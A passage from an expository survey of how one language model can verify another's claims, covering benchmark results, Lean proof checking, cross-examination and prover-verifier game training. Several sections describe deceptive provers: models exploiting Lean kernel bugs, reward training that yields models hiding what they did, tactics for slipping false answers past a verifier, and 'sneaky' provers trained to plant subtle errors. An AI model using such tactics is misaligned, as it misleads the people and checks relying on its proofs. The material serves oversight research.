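| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek Harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
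| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Differences of a few points mean little, since the totals for Sol and Terra varied by two or three points from run to run. A model can match another at finding certificates but do worse at carrying out a protocol. Kimi K3 is the clearest example. It passed as many single-certificate cases as GPT-5.6 Luna but only 3 multi-round cases, while Luna passed 10.

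Shu and colleagues selected the cases for difficulty, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at proofs in general. They kept a case only if Sol solved it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without that help. This may favour Sol slightly, because Sol had solved every case with help and nobody had checked whether the other companies' models could.

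The models relied heavily on their tools, so a pass reflects the combined ability of a model and the programs it writes. On 18 selected single-certificate cases, Sol's passes fell from 12 to 2 when it could only send messages to the verifier, and Terra's fell from 10 to 2.

### When the method is right and the proof fails

In the run that Shu and colleagues analysed, Sol failed 16 of the 40 multi-round cases and Terra failed 31. Sol had found the right method in half of its failures, and Terra in just under a quarter.

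The researchers also looked for errors of execution, such as sending a message in the wrong format, losing track of what the verifier had said, repeating a step or exceeding a resource limit. They found such errors in 7 of Sol's failures and 18 of Terra's. These counts overlap with the judgements about method, because a model can misunderstand the mathematics and also send a malformed message.

Terra's results with different instructions help to separate the causes of failure. Advice about procedure alone, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised its passes from 9 to 14. Terra needed no further mathematical help in those extra cases, so its earlier failure was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem. General hints about the method left its passes at 9. With these hints, the cases in which Terra lacked an adequate method fell from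 24 to 18, but those in which it had roughly the right approach and still failed rose from 7 to 13.

B should find out why a proof failed before concluding anything about A. A wrong value in a certificate and a missing bracket both lead to rejection, but a missing bracket isn't evidence of whether A has the solution. A model that works slowly can also seem not to know the solution. Sol's failed runs averaged 532 seconds, close to the time limit, while its successful ones averaged 269.

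B can let A try again after a failed attempt. This is safe with the divisor certificate, because no false answer can pass. In a protocol with coin tosses, B must start over with new tosses each time. If B let A correct its answer about the same shuffled graph, A could give the other answer and pass. Each new attempt also gives a false claim another chance to pass. With a soundness error of 2^-24, the chance that a false claim passes at least once in a thousand attempts is up to about 1 in 17,000. B can allow that many attempts if it plans for them and sets a stricter threshold at the start.

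If B doesn't know whether a claim is true, it can also ask A to prove either the claim or its opposite. Shu and colleagues propose this for a future version of the benchmark, in which a model earns credit only if the verifier accepts exactly one side. Neither the examiner nor the verifier needs to know the answer, so the method would work even for open questions, such as whether a certain highly regular graph with 99 nodes exists. If A proves neither side, B learns nothing about the claim and little about A.

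### What a Lean proof shows

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, extends this kind of checking to much of mathematics. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A Lean proof is a witness like the multipliers −2 and 3, though often a very long one. A sends it in one message, and B can check it by running the kernel, without having to understand it.

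Skill with interactive protocols seems to carry over somewhat to such tools. Across the eleven sets of scores on Merlin-Bench, models that passed more cases in the first two tiers tended to pass more in the third. General ability could explain this, so Shu and colleagues also had Sol write a study guide based on its work on the first two tiers. On an enlarged set of 48 formal cases, Terra passed 51 per cent with Sol's guide and 36 per cent with one Terra wrote without seeing any worked attempts. Some of that gain may come from the guide having a stronger author.

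A Lean proof trivially passes the extractor's test for knowledge, because the message is itself the witness. B learns that A has a proof, but not whether A devised it or copied it from a library. B could then present the proof to a third model as its own work. To test A's ability, B should choose a new statement whose proof A can't look up.

B also has to check that the formal statement means what A said in ordinary language. Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 because this simplifies many proofs. A can therefore give a valid Lean proof that some number has a reciprocal of 0, although in ordinary mathematics no number does.

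A program can also meet its formal description without doing what A claims it does. If A claims that its program sorts lists, but the description requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, since anything follows from them. For example, any theorem about all whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3 is true because there are no such numbers.

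B can write the formal statement itself and have A supply only the proof. A then can't slip in a convenient definition, though B may still mistranslate the English sentence. If A writes the statement, B has to read it and every definition it uses. That is usually far less work than following the proof, but no program can do it for B, because the English sentence has no exact meaning to compare the statement with.

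Shu and colleagues cite two results that OpenAI obtained with language models. The first concerns distances between points in a plane, and human mathematicians checked its written proof. The second is a September 2026 manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and it comes with a Lean proof. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the one in the text instead of having to follow the whole argument.

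### Bugs in the checker

The guarantee against every prover depends on the checking program doing what its designers intended. This is easy to confirm for the divisor check, which needs only a few lines of code. Lean's kernel is much larger, and in 2026 people found several soundness bugs in it, errors that let it accept a proof of something false. One allowed a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whether a simple rule for changing numbers always leads to 1. The kernel had mishandled a nested inductive type, which is a complicated kind of definition.

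Even if Lean's kernel has no bugs, code in a Lean file can change how Lean reads the rest of the file, so that a familiar-looking theorem means something different. It can also run programs while Lean processes the file. B should therefore open A's file only in an isolated environment, export the finished proof as plain data, and check that data against B's own copy of the statement. A tool called Comparator does this.

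In 2026, a specialist in formal methods and a specialist in Lean made a public bet of $256 on whether these precautions will be enough. One of them predicts that, within a year, somebody will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is flawed. To count, the proof must be examined by at least two experienced Lean programmers, and its flaw must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one.

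Both expect more bugs and expect AI models to exploit them. The one who predicts a successful deception points to how companies train models. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, it gets the same reward for finding a bug as for finding a proof, so training may produce models that are good at hiding what they have done. The other thinks experts would notice quickly, because a trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail some other check. In the fake disproof, writing the faulty definition out as ordinary Lean code and reading it back in produced an error before it reached the kernel.

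They disagree about whether a false proof could fool experts who are already suspicious. B may have no such experts to consult, and if it acts as soon as the kernel accepts a proof, finding a flaw two hours later is too late to prevent the damage. B can reduce the risk by checking the exported proof with several kernels written by different people, since a false proof would then have to pass all of them. This protects B less if the kernels share a mistake. Lean users are also working on a kernel with a formal proof that it is correct, but they have not finished the part that covers nested inductive types.

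## One language model questioning another

Most claims that language models make to one another have no certificate that a program could check. If A says that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard, B has only its own judgement and A's answers to its questions. B can question A about the claim and look for contradictions or weak steps. B can also test A on other questions to which B already has the answers. Researchers have tried both methods with frozen models.

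### Looking for contradictions

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed cross-examination from the courtroom. One model makes a claim. A second model, the examiner, is told to test it and sends the first model a list of questions. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. In the Augustus example, the examiner asked whether beards were common among Roman emperors and whether any record or painting showed Augustus with one. The other model answered no to both, and the examiner rejected the claim.

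The same model can play both roles if it is given different instructions for each. When an early version of ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times and took the majority verdict, it caught 76 to 84 per cent of the false ones, depending on the set of questions. Of the claims it rejected, 82 to 87 per cent were false. When the researchers simply asked it whether it was sure, it caught only 18 to 36 per cent of its false claims.

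Cross-examination exposes a model's false belief when it clashes with the model's other beliefs, so it works badly when the false beliefs fit together. *LM vs LM* reports a manual review of 96 examinations, in which about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim also had false answers from the model being questioned. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each. Both of the model's statements are true of a cube, so they are consistent with each other.

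### A challenge to the weakest step

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster structure the questioning as prover-verifier deliberation, a fixed procedure modelled on interactive proofs. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows.

1. The prover picks an answer and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims that the verifier can check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning.
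2. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges. To challenge, it picks the sub-claim that seems least justified and asks a question about it.
3. The prover defends that sub-claim. It may change its answer if it finds a mistake.
4. The verifier decides again. An attempt that reaches twelve verifier turns without a verdict counts as a rejection.

The verifier sees what the prover sends but not its private reasoning.

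One test question is how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus, a virus that carries its genes as RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, chose the option of sequencing a DNA copy of the genes and then developing a test that uses real-time PCR, a method that detects genetic material by copying it many times. One of its five sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged this, pointing out that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet replied that direct sequencing exists, but copying into DNA is the established and validated method for diagnostic kits. Haiku accepted the answer, which was correct.

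Haiku's objection was sound, and Sonnet kept its answer only by weakening "must" to "is standard practice". The protocol records changes to the answer but not to the argument, so this exchange counts as one in which the prover revised nothing. Haiku also had no reference work to consult about standard practice, so it had to decide from its own knowledge whether Sonnet's reply was true.

The researchers call an answer high-confidence if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it. If A changed its answer under questioning, the answer stays out of this set even if B accepted it in the end, because the change suggests that A was unsure. Two numbers describe the set:

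coverage = Pr[the answer is high-confidence]

precision = Pr[the answer is correct, given that it is high-confidence].

B can raise precision by accepting fewer answers, but this lowers coverage. The protocol is meant to sort answers by confidence. B uses the high-confidence ones and can send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

### How many wrong answers get through

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard for non-specialists even with access to the web. Each question has four options. The table also includes a simpler method, self-consistency, in which the prover answers each question eight times independently, and its answer counts as high-confidence if all eight agree.

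| Prover and check | Coverage | Precision | Correct among the rest | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, playing both roles in one reply | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6, checked by Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
| The same pair, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, eight samples that agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |
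| GPT-5.4, checked by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | about 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked by Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | about 4 |

The 84.2 per cent for Sonnet and Haiku is less impressive than it looks, because Sonnet was right on 76.8 per cent of all the questions. The percentages work out to 46 wrong answers from Sonnet, of which Haiku accepted 24. That is just over half, well above the one-in-three limit for an interactive proof, even though Sonnet was meant to answer correctly.

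Haiku did better when its instructions required it to challenge at least once before accepting, letting through 13 of 40 wrong answers. GPT-5.4-mini let through 2 of GPT-5.4's 44 wrong answers, but it also withheld 71 of the 154 right ones. As with the certificates for greatest common divisors, a rejection by such a verifier is weak evidence that the answer is false.

*Trust but Verify* judges each pair mainly by the gap, which is the precision minus the accuracy of the remaining answers. The gap is 32 points for Sonnet and Haiku but only 6.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite. The researchers take the small gap as a sign that Flash-Lite was a poor verifier. But the gap also depends on the prover. Pro was right on 94.4 per cent of the questions, so almost any large group of its answers would be mostly right, including the ones Flash-Lite withheld. Flash-Lite withheld 8 of Pro's 11 wrong answers,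 a larger share than Haiku withheld of Sonnet's, though it also withheld about 40 per cent of Pro's right answers.

The first row of the table shows that Sonnet reached almost the same precision when it wrote both parts of the dialogue in a single reply as when Haiku checked it. Breaking an answer into sub-claims and challenging one of them seems to help even when a model does it alone. But Sonnet approved its own answer every time unless the instructions required a challenge. When they did, 70 per cent of the answers it withheld were right.

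### Asking the same question eight times

Self-consistency was more precise than either version of the dialogue between Sonnet and Haiku. Of the 142 answers it reported, 12 were wrong, compared with 13 of 129 for the dialogue with a forced challenge. The dialogue costs less because it needs about three or six model calls instead of eight, and some of those go to the cheaper Haiku.

The two methods make partly different mistakes, because sampling tests whether A repeats its answer and the dialogue tests whether A can defend it. A model can give the same wrong answer in all eight samples. When the samples agreed, the dialogue withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers, but it also withheld 27 right ones. On the 22 questions where the verifier was satisfied but the samples disagreed, the prover's answer was right only 13 times.

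If B can use both methods, it can rely most on the answers that pass both. There were 107 of these, and 103 were right. B can use self-consistency only if it can ask A the question in separate conversations, because within one conversation A sees its earlier answers and can repeat them. If A is dishonest, it could also choose one answer and give it every time.

### When the verifier is out of its depth

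Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. It is far harder than GPQA Diamond, and Sonnet 4.6 answered only 20.1 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers tried three pairs of models.

| Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Precision | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | −7.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | +4.3 |
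| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | +27.9 |

The answers that Haiku accepted were less likely to be right than the ones it withheld. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not assess. This is plausible, but the pattern may be partly due to chance. If the pair answered the same 513 questions as GPT-5.5 and Gemini, about 24 of its 159 accepted answers were right, against 79 of the other 354. If Haiku's verdicts had nothing to do with correctness, a difference that large would still arise about one time in 15. It is safer to conclude that Haiku's acceptance was no evidence either way on these questions than that it was evidence against an answer.

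The strongest pair did much better, but B still couldn't rely on an answer just because it had been accepted. Gemini accepted 268 of GPT-5.5's answers, 110 of which were wrong.

The gap is a difference between two accuracies, and calculating an accuracy requires the correct answers. The researchers call the gap's collapse a "ground-truth-free signal" that the verifier has reached its limits, which can't be right as stated. They had an answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, but B has none when it asks A a question whose answer it doesn't know.

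B can see some things without an answer key, such as how often it accepts, how long the exchanges last and how often A changes its mind. How often it accepts is a poor guide to the accuracy gap between accepted answers and the rest. Gemini accepted 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's mathematics answers and 64 per cent of its engineering answers, but the accepted answers were 49 points more accurate than the rest in mathematics and 24 points less accurate in engineering. The engineering figure is rough, since there were only 25 questions. A sudden drop in acceptance can be a warning. For example, Haiku accepted 77 per cent of Sonnet's answers on GPQA Diamond but only 31 per cent here. A low rate alone isn't a bad sign, though, since GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 43 per cent of answers on GPQA Diamond and nearly all of those were right.

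B should first check whether its verdicts are informative by testing them on questions from the same field whose answers it already has. About a hundred questions would usually be enough to detect a gap of 28 points, but detecting a gap of 4 points would take several thousand.

### A prover that tries to mislead

All these results come from provers that defended their own best answer. *Trust but Verify* states this assumption and warns that a strategic prover, or two models working together, could defeat the protocol. Unlike a soundness bound, the precision figures apply only to an honest prover, and they may be far too high for one that tries to deceive B.

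Such a model has several ways to exploit the protocol. A chooses its own sub-claims, so it can offer four true ones and hide the error in how they combine. It can rest the argument on a specialised fact that B can't check. It can also never change its answer, which keeps it eligible for the high-confidence set.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, no matter how the prover replies. The questioning model may sense that a sub-claim looks weak, but that judgment has no known chance of catching a false claim.

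### Why retries weaken the check

*Trust but Verify* also tries a version in which A can start again after a rejection, with a summary of the failed attempts. The protocol stops at the first answer that the verifier accepts without revision. In one configuration, A had up to six attempts.

Suppose a wrong answer passes a single attempt with probability 0.1. It fails six independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so it passes at least once with probability

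1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47.

Retries help a right answer much less than a wrong one. A right answer that passes one attempt with probability 0.8 is almost certain to pass at least one of six, while a wrong answer's chance of passing rises from 0.1 to 0.47. If B starts out 50 per cent confident in A's answer, acceptance at the only attempt raises this to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. Acceptance at some point in six attempts raises it only to 1/(1 + 0.47), or 68 per cent. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in ten therefore cannot safely allow as many retries as a program with a tiny soundness error.

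Real attempts aren't independent, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figure. If B catches a flaw once, it may catch it every time, which would help B. But A can see from the summary which arguments have failed and replace them with ones that B is less able to check.

*Trust but Verify* reports further runs on the 198 GPQA questions, with and without retries. The verifier accepted 108 answers without retries, 7 of them wrong, and 158 with retries, 18 of them wrong. Precision fell from 93.5 to 88.6 per cent with retries, but the margins of error overlap, so chance may explain part of the fall. Precision without retries was also well above the 84.2 per cent in the main results for Sonnet and Haiku, though at a lower coverage of 55 per cent, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

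Retries did no visible harm when GPT-5.5-pro checked Gemini 3.1 Pro. Precision was 97.3 per cent at 75 per cent coverage, with about 29 calls per question. But Gemini's final answers were right on 93 per cent of the questions, so there were few wrong answers that GPT-5.5-pro could have accepted.

B can make better use of six attempts by running all of them and counting the passes. If it requires at least four passes, it accepts the wrong answer in the example about once in 800 times, but still accepts the right one 90 per cent of the time. These figures again assume independent attempts. B should at least have a count of A's attempts, because an acceptance after five rejections is much weaker evidence than an acceptance at the first attempt.

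### Questions whose answers B already has

B can avoid judging A's arguments by asking questions to which it already knows the answers, as it did with the shuffled graphs. But it is difficult to find ordinary questions that are hard for A and that B can still mark. *Ask-E* (2026) points out that a model examining another this way normally has to be the more capable of the two, since it must produce both the question and the answer.

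*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids this problem by having a computer supply the answer. Each model writes a short program and asks the others what it will print. For example, B might write a program that reverses the word "strawberry" and deletes every third letter of the result. B can get the answer, "yrebars", by running the program, but A has to work it out without running anything.

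The questions were multiple-choice. The model that set a question also wrote nine wrong answers, and on each attempt a model saw the right answer and three of the nine in random order. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance on each question, so it gets ten in a row right only about once in a million times. The researchers repeated the attempts until they had a stable estimate of how often the model was right. Each model had 50 rounds, with up to three tries in each to write a program that ran without errors and differed enough from its earlier ones.

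To see whether weaker models could test stronger ones, the researchers gave two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, questions written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5. These questions were enough to distinguish the two Sonnets. The ranking of all six models barely changed when the Sonnets later set questions too. Three of the six models at first wrote questions they could not answer themselves, but this did not make the marking worse.

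A model can also make itself look more capable by choosing which questions to ask. When the researchers kept only the questions that the model that wrote them could answer reliably, four of the six models did better, relative to the other players, on their own questions than on anyone else's. Sonnet 3.5 came close, and Haiku 3.5 had written no questions that it could answer reliably enough. If B wants to know what A can do, it should therefore choose the questions itself rather than accept a set chosen by A.

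This success is limited. The weaker side was a group of four models, so the experiment doesn't show how well one weak model would do alone. A model that can run code solves every question immediately, as Gould and colleagues acknowledge, so B would have to be sure that A had no such tool. The question-setters might also all overlook the same weakness. Most importantly, a good score shows only that A can trace a program without running it, which gives B little reason to believe A's answers about medicine or history.

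### When the answer key may be wrong

For questions outside programming, B needs another way to establish the correct answer. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models test one another in subjects ranging from natural science to linguistics. The questioner had to submit a question, its answer and a procedure for verifying that answer before the opponent saw anything. Three other models acted as judges, and the question went ahead only if all three found it valid. They then marked the opponent's reply by majority vote. The questioner could see how the opponent had done in earlier rounds and target its weak points.

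Over 3,600 rounds, models that answered well were not always good at setting questions.

| Model | Own questions the judges rejected | Rounds in which it exposed a failure | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 23.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 20.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 13.1% | 5.3% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.0% | 4.4% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.8% | 3.1% | 64.7% |

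Some rejected questions had a worked solution that contradicted the submitted answer. Others were about a program's output but didn't specify the version of the programming language, which the output depended on. Sometimes the questioner found a flaw while checking its answer and corrected its reasoning but not the question.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) found a wider gap between strong and weak models. Given up to five attempts per topic, four leading models always wrote a well-posed question and answered it correctly. GPT-3.5 did so for 8 of 44 topics.

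These results are discouraging for a weak B that writes both question and answer unaided. Flash-Lite exposed a failure in about 11 of its 360 rounds as questioner. If 4 per cent of the questions the judges approved had wrong answer keys, that could account for all 11. The judges are language models too, so they may share the questioner's mistake and mark a correct reply as wrong. SKATE doesn't have this problem, because running the program determines the correct answer.

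Asking several models the same question can expose a wrong answer key. In *MathDuels* (2026), every model attempts every mathematics problem that it didn't write. If several strong models independently agree on an answer that differs from the author's, B should suspect that the author's answer is wrong.

The failures that Chen and colleagues recorded seem to reflect lasting weaknesses in the models, at least on average. They used two games between each pair to find subjects in which a model had failed, then looked at new questions in two later games. When the same questioner returned to such a subject, the model failed 31.4 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent in subjects where it had not failed before. With questions from a different model, the figures were 18.3 and 3.6 per cent. A faulty answer key would explain a single failure, but is less likely to be the explanation when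 the model also fails another model's questions on the same subject. So if A claims to know a subject and gets one question wrong, B has reason to ask more questions in the same area, preferably from another source.

### Security questions

Banks ask customers for the name of a childhood pet because an impostor is unlikely to know it. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten language models to write similar security questions, whose answers would reveal whether the respondent was another copy of the same model. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without being told the purpose. Finally, each model was shown a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own.

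The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker and varied the order of the options. Each model gave more than 45,000 verdicts. Many questions were meant to draw out arbitrary choices, for example by asking for an invented creature with three special powers. Others asked for a poem or a count of the letter "e" in a sentence.

No model recognised itself consistently. Some picked their own answers more often than chance, while others did so less often. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time. If GPT-3.5 had been unable to tell the answers apart, it would have been right about half the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models were picking whichever answer seemed best. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer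 they preferred, without mentioning authorship. The researchers had no independent measure of quality, so this remains a conjecture.

Unlike in SKATE, the questioner in this test had no answer key. Each model had to guess what it would have said, with no memory of saying it. Models also did no better with their own questions than with questions other models had written. A bank's security question works because the customer remembers private facts, such as the name of a childhood pet. Language models have no such memories and learn from much the same public text.

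On some questions, a model picked out its own answer more than 90 per cent of the time, usually because the answer had a distinctive opening or format. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Opus often began by saying that an AI could not really do what the question asked. When answers were limited to 100 words, Opus recognised 82 per cent of its answers that had such a preamble and 62 per cent of those with neither a preamble nor a refusal. With longer answers, some models' choices depended more on the order in which the answers appeared. A set of well-chosen questions might identify a model that answers naturally, but another model could easily copy habits like these after seeing a few replies.

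## Training models to prove and to check

When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers on GPQA Diamond, it accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Nobody had trained Haiku to spot a convincing wrong answer or Sonnet to write for a weaker reader, but developers can train models for both tasks.

Training A only to get answers right can make its work harder to check. OpenAI's summary of one experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking a heavily trained model's solutions as checking a less trained model's. The full paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers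 were still right.

Rewarding A whenever B accepts an answer would also reward A when B accepts a wrong answer, so B has to learn from these mistakes while A is learning to exploit them.

### A game with two players

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to say yes, whatever the right answer is. When the right answer is yes, the prover gains by sending whatever helps the verifier confirm it. When the right answer is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier, which gives the verifier practice at resisting deception.

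These rewards don't guarantee a reliable test, because the outcome also depends on which player settles on a strategy first and whether the players have seen the question by then. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the question | A good protocol is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover |
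| The prover chooses first, and the verifier chooses before seeing the question | The prover's messages tell the verifier nothing |
| The verifier sees the question before choosing | The verifier picks a rule that suits this one question and doesn't need the prover |

When the players choose in turn, the relevant idea is a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other responds with whatever is best for itself. The leader anticipates that response when it chooses, and in equilibrium neither player can do better by changing its strategy.

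Suppose the verifier leads by committing to accept every long, confident argument. The prover would then produce such arguments for false claims too, so the verifier does better with a rule that no argument for a false claim can satisfy. Anil and colleagues prove that if a complete and sound protocol exists, the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

If the prover leads, its best strategy is to send useless messages. The prover's penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half of the claims are true. If the messages contain no information, the verifier can only answer 50 per cent every time, and the prover's average penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90 per cent to true claims and 10 per cent to false ones, the average penalty rises to (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20.

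Anil and colleagues tested the game on small images, each containing a blue or a red plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but it could inspect only part of the image, and the prover could send it a position to inspect. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent the position of the patch most likely to be mistaken for one, and the verifier inspected that patch and output "no".

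The researchers then froze the verifier and went on training the prover to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. When they optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99 per cent of the false claims. A verifier trained with a prover that always tried to help rejected none of them. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, but precision can't be zero when a verifier accepts every true claim. The text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

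A verifier whose prover has always been honest can learn to trust a signal without checking anything. If the two have only trained as partners, their high success rate is poor evidence that the verifier could catch a lie.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training, or pretraining, used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Each round had three steps.

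1. The researchers trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. The solutions came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Half of the time, its instructions asked for a helpful solution. The other half, they asked for a "sneaky" one, with a subtle flaw that changed the answer.
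3. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round.

Each round started from the original versions of both models, so only the verifier's training data carried over. A trick that worked in one round became a training example for the verifier in the next.

The reward prioritized convincing the verifier. The prover wrote several solutions to each problem, and any that the verifier scored no higher than their average received −1. A solution that scored 0.8 above the average, for example, received +0.8 if it suited the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) and −0.8 if it didn't.

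The researchers also tried a reward that put the role first, and training went worse. The helpful and sneaky provers seem to have developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. With the first reward, a very small classifier could tell the provers' solutions apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last. With the role-first reward, the solutions remained easy to tell apart.

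The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In an early solution to a problem about exam times, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later round, it had to split the cost of paint between two people with 1,150 square feet to cover. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The prover's only mistake was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then correctly rounded 3.25 up to four gallons and split the $200 cost into $100 each.

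### What the training achieved

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to deceive them, using three different rewards. Over five rounds of training, these attacks generally needed more and more steps to succeed. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

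Training went much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one prover answered a question about a man's age with "385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for every verifier size, so poor settings may explain some of these differences.

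The main human study gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers dropped four contractors whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems.

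There is less evidence that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. The evidence comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in later rounds, while practice could have raised it and hidden part of a real decline. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. They suspected that the comparison overstated the tax, because the prover's working also had to serve as its explanation. They proposed having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

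### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee (2026) tried this proposal in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They give Kirchner's accuracies as 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent with training for correctness alone. In their own experiment, they trained a solver only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it was given the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

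| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| One prover trained in a game like Kirchner's | 22.3% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |

The tax appeared again. The translator removed almost all of it and kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee point out that the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

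The translator doesn't correct the solver's mistakes, so about 43 per cent of its proofs support a wrong answer, and B still needs a verifier that rejects them.

It is less clear that the translations were easier to check. They generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a text can be coherent at each step and still leave out reasoning that only a strong model could supply.

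### Keeping the checker up to date

Later work has mostly supported training the prover and verifier together when the verifier's judgement guides the prover's learning. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested freezing the verifier while the prover continued to improve. The verifier made more and more mistakes, and results were worse on all five benchmarks than when both models learned.

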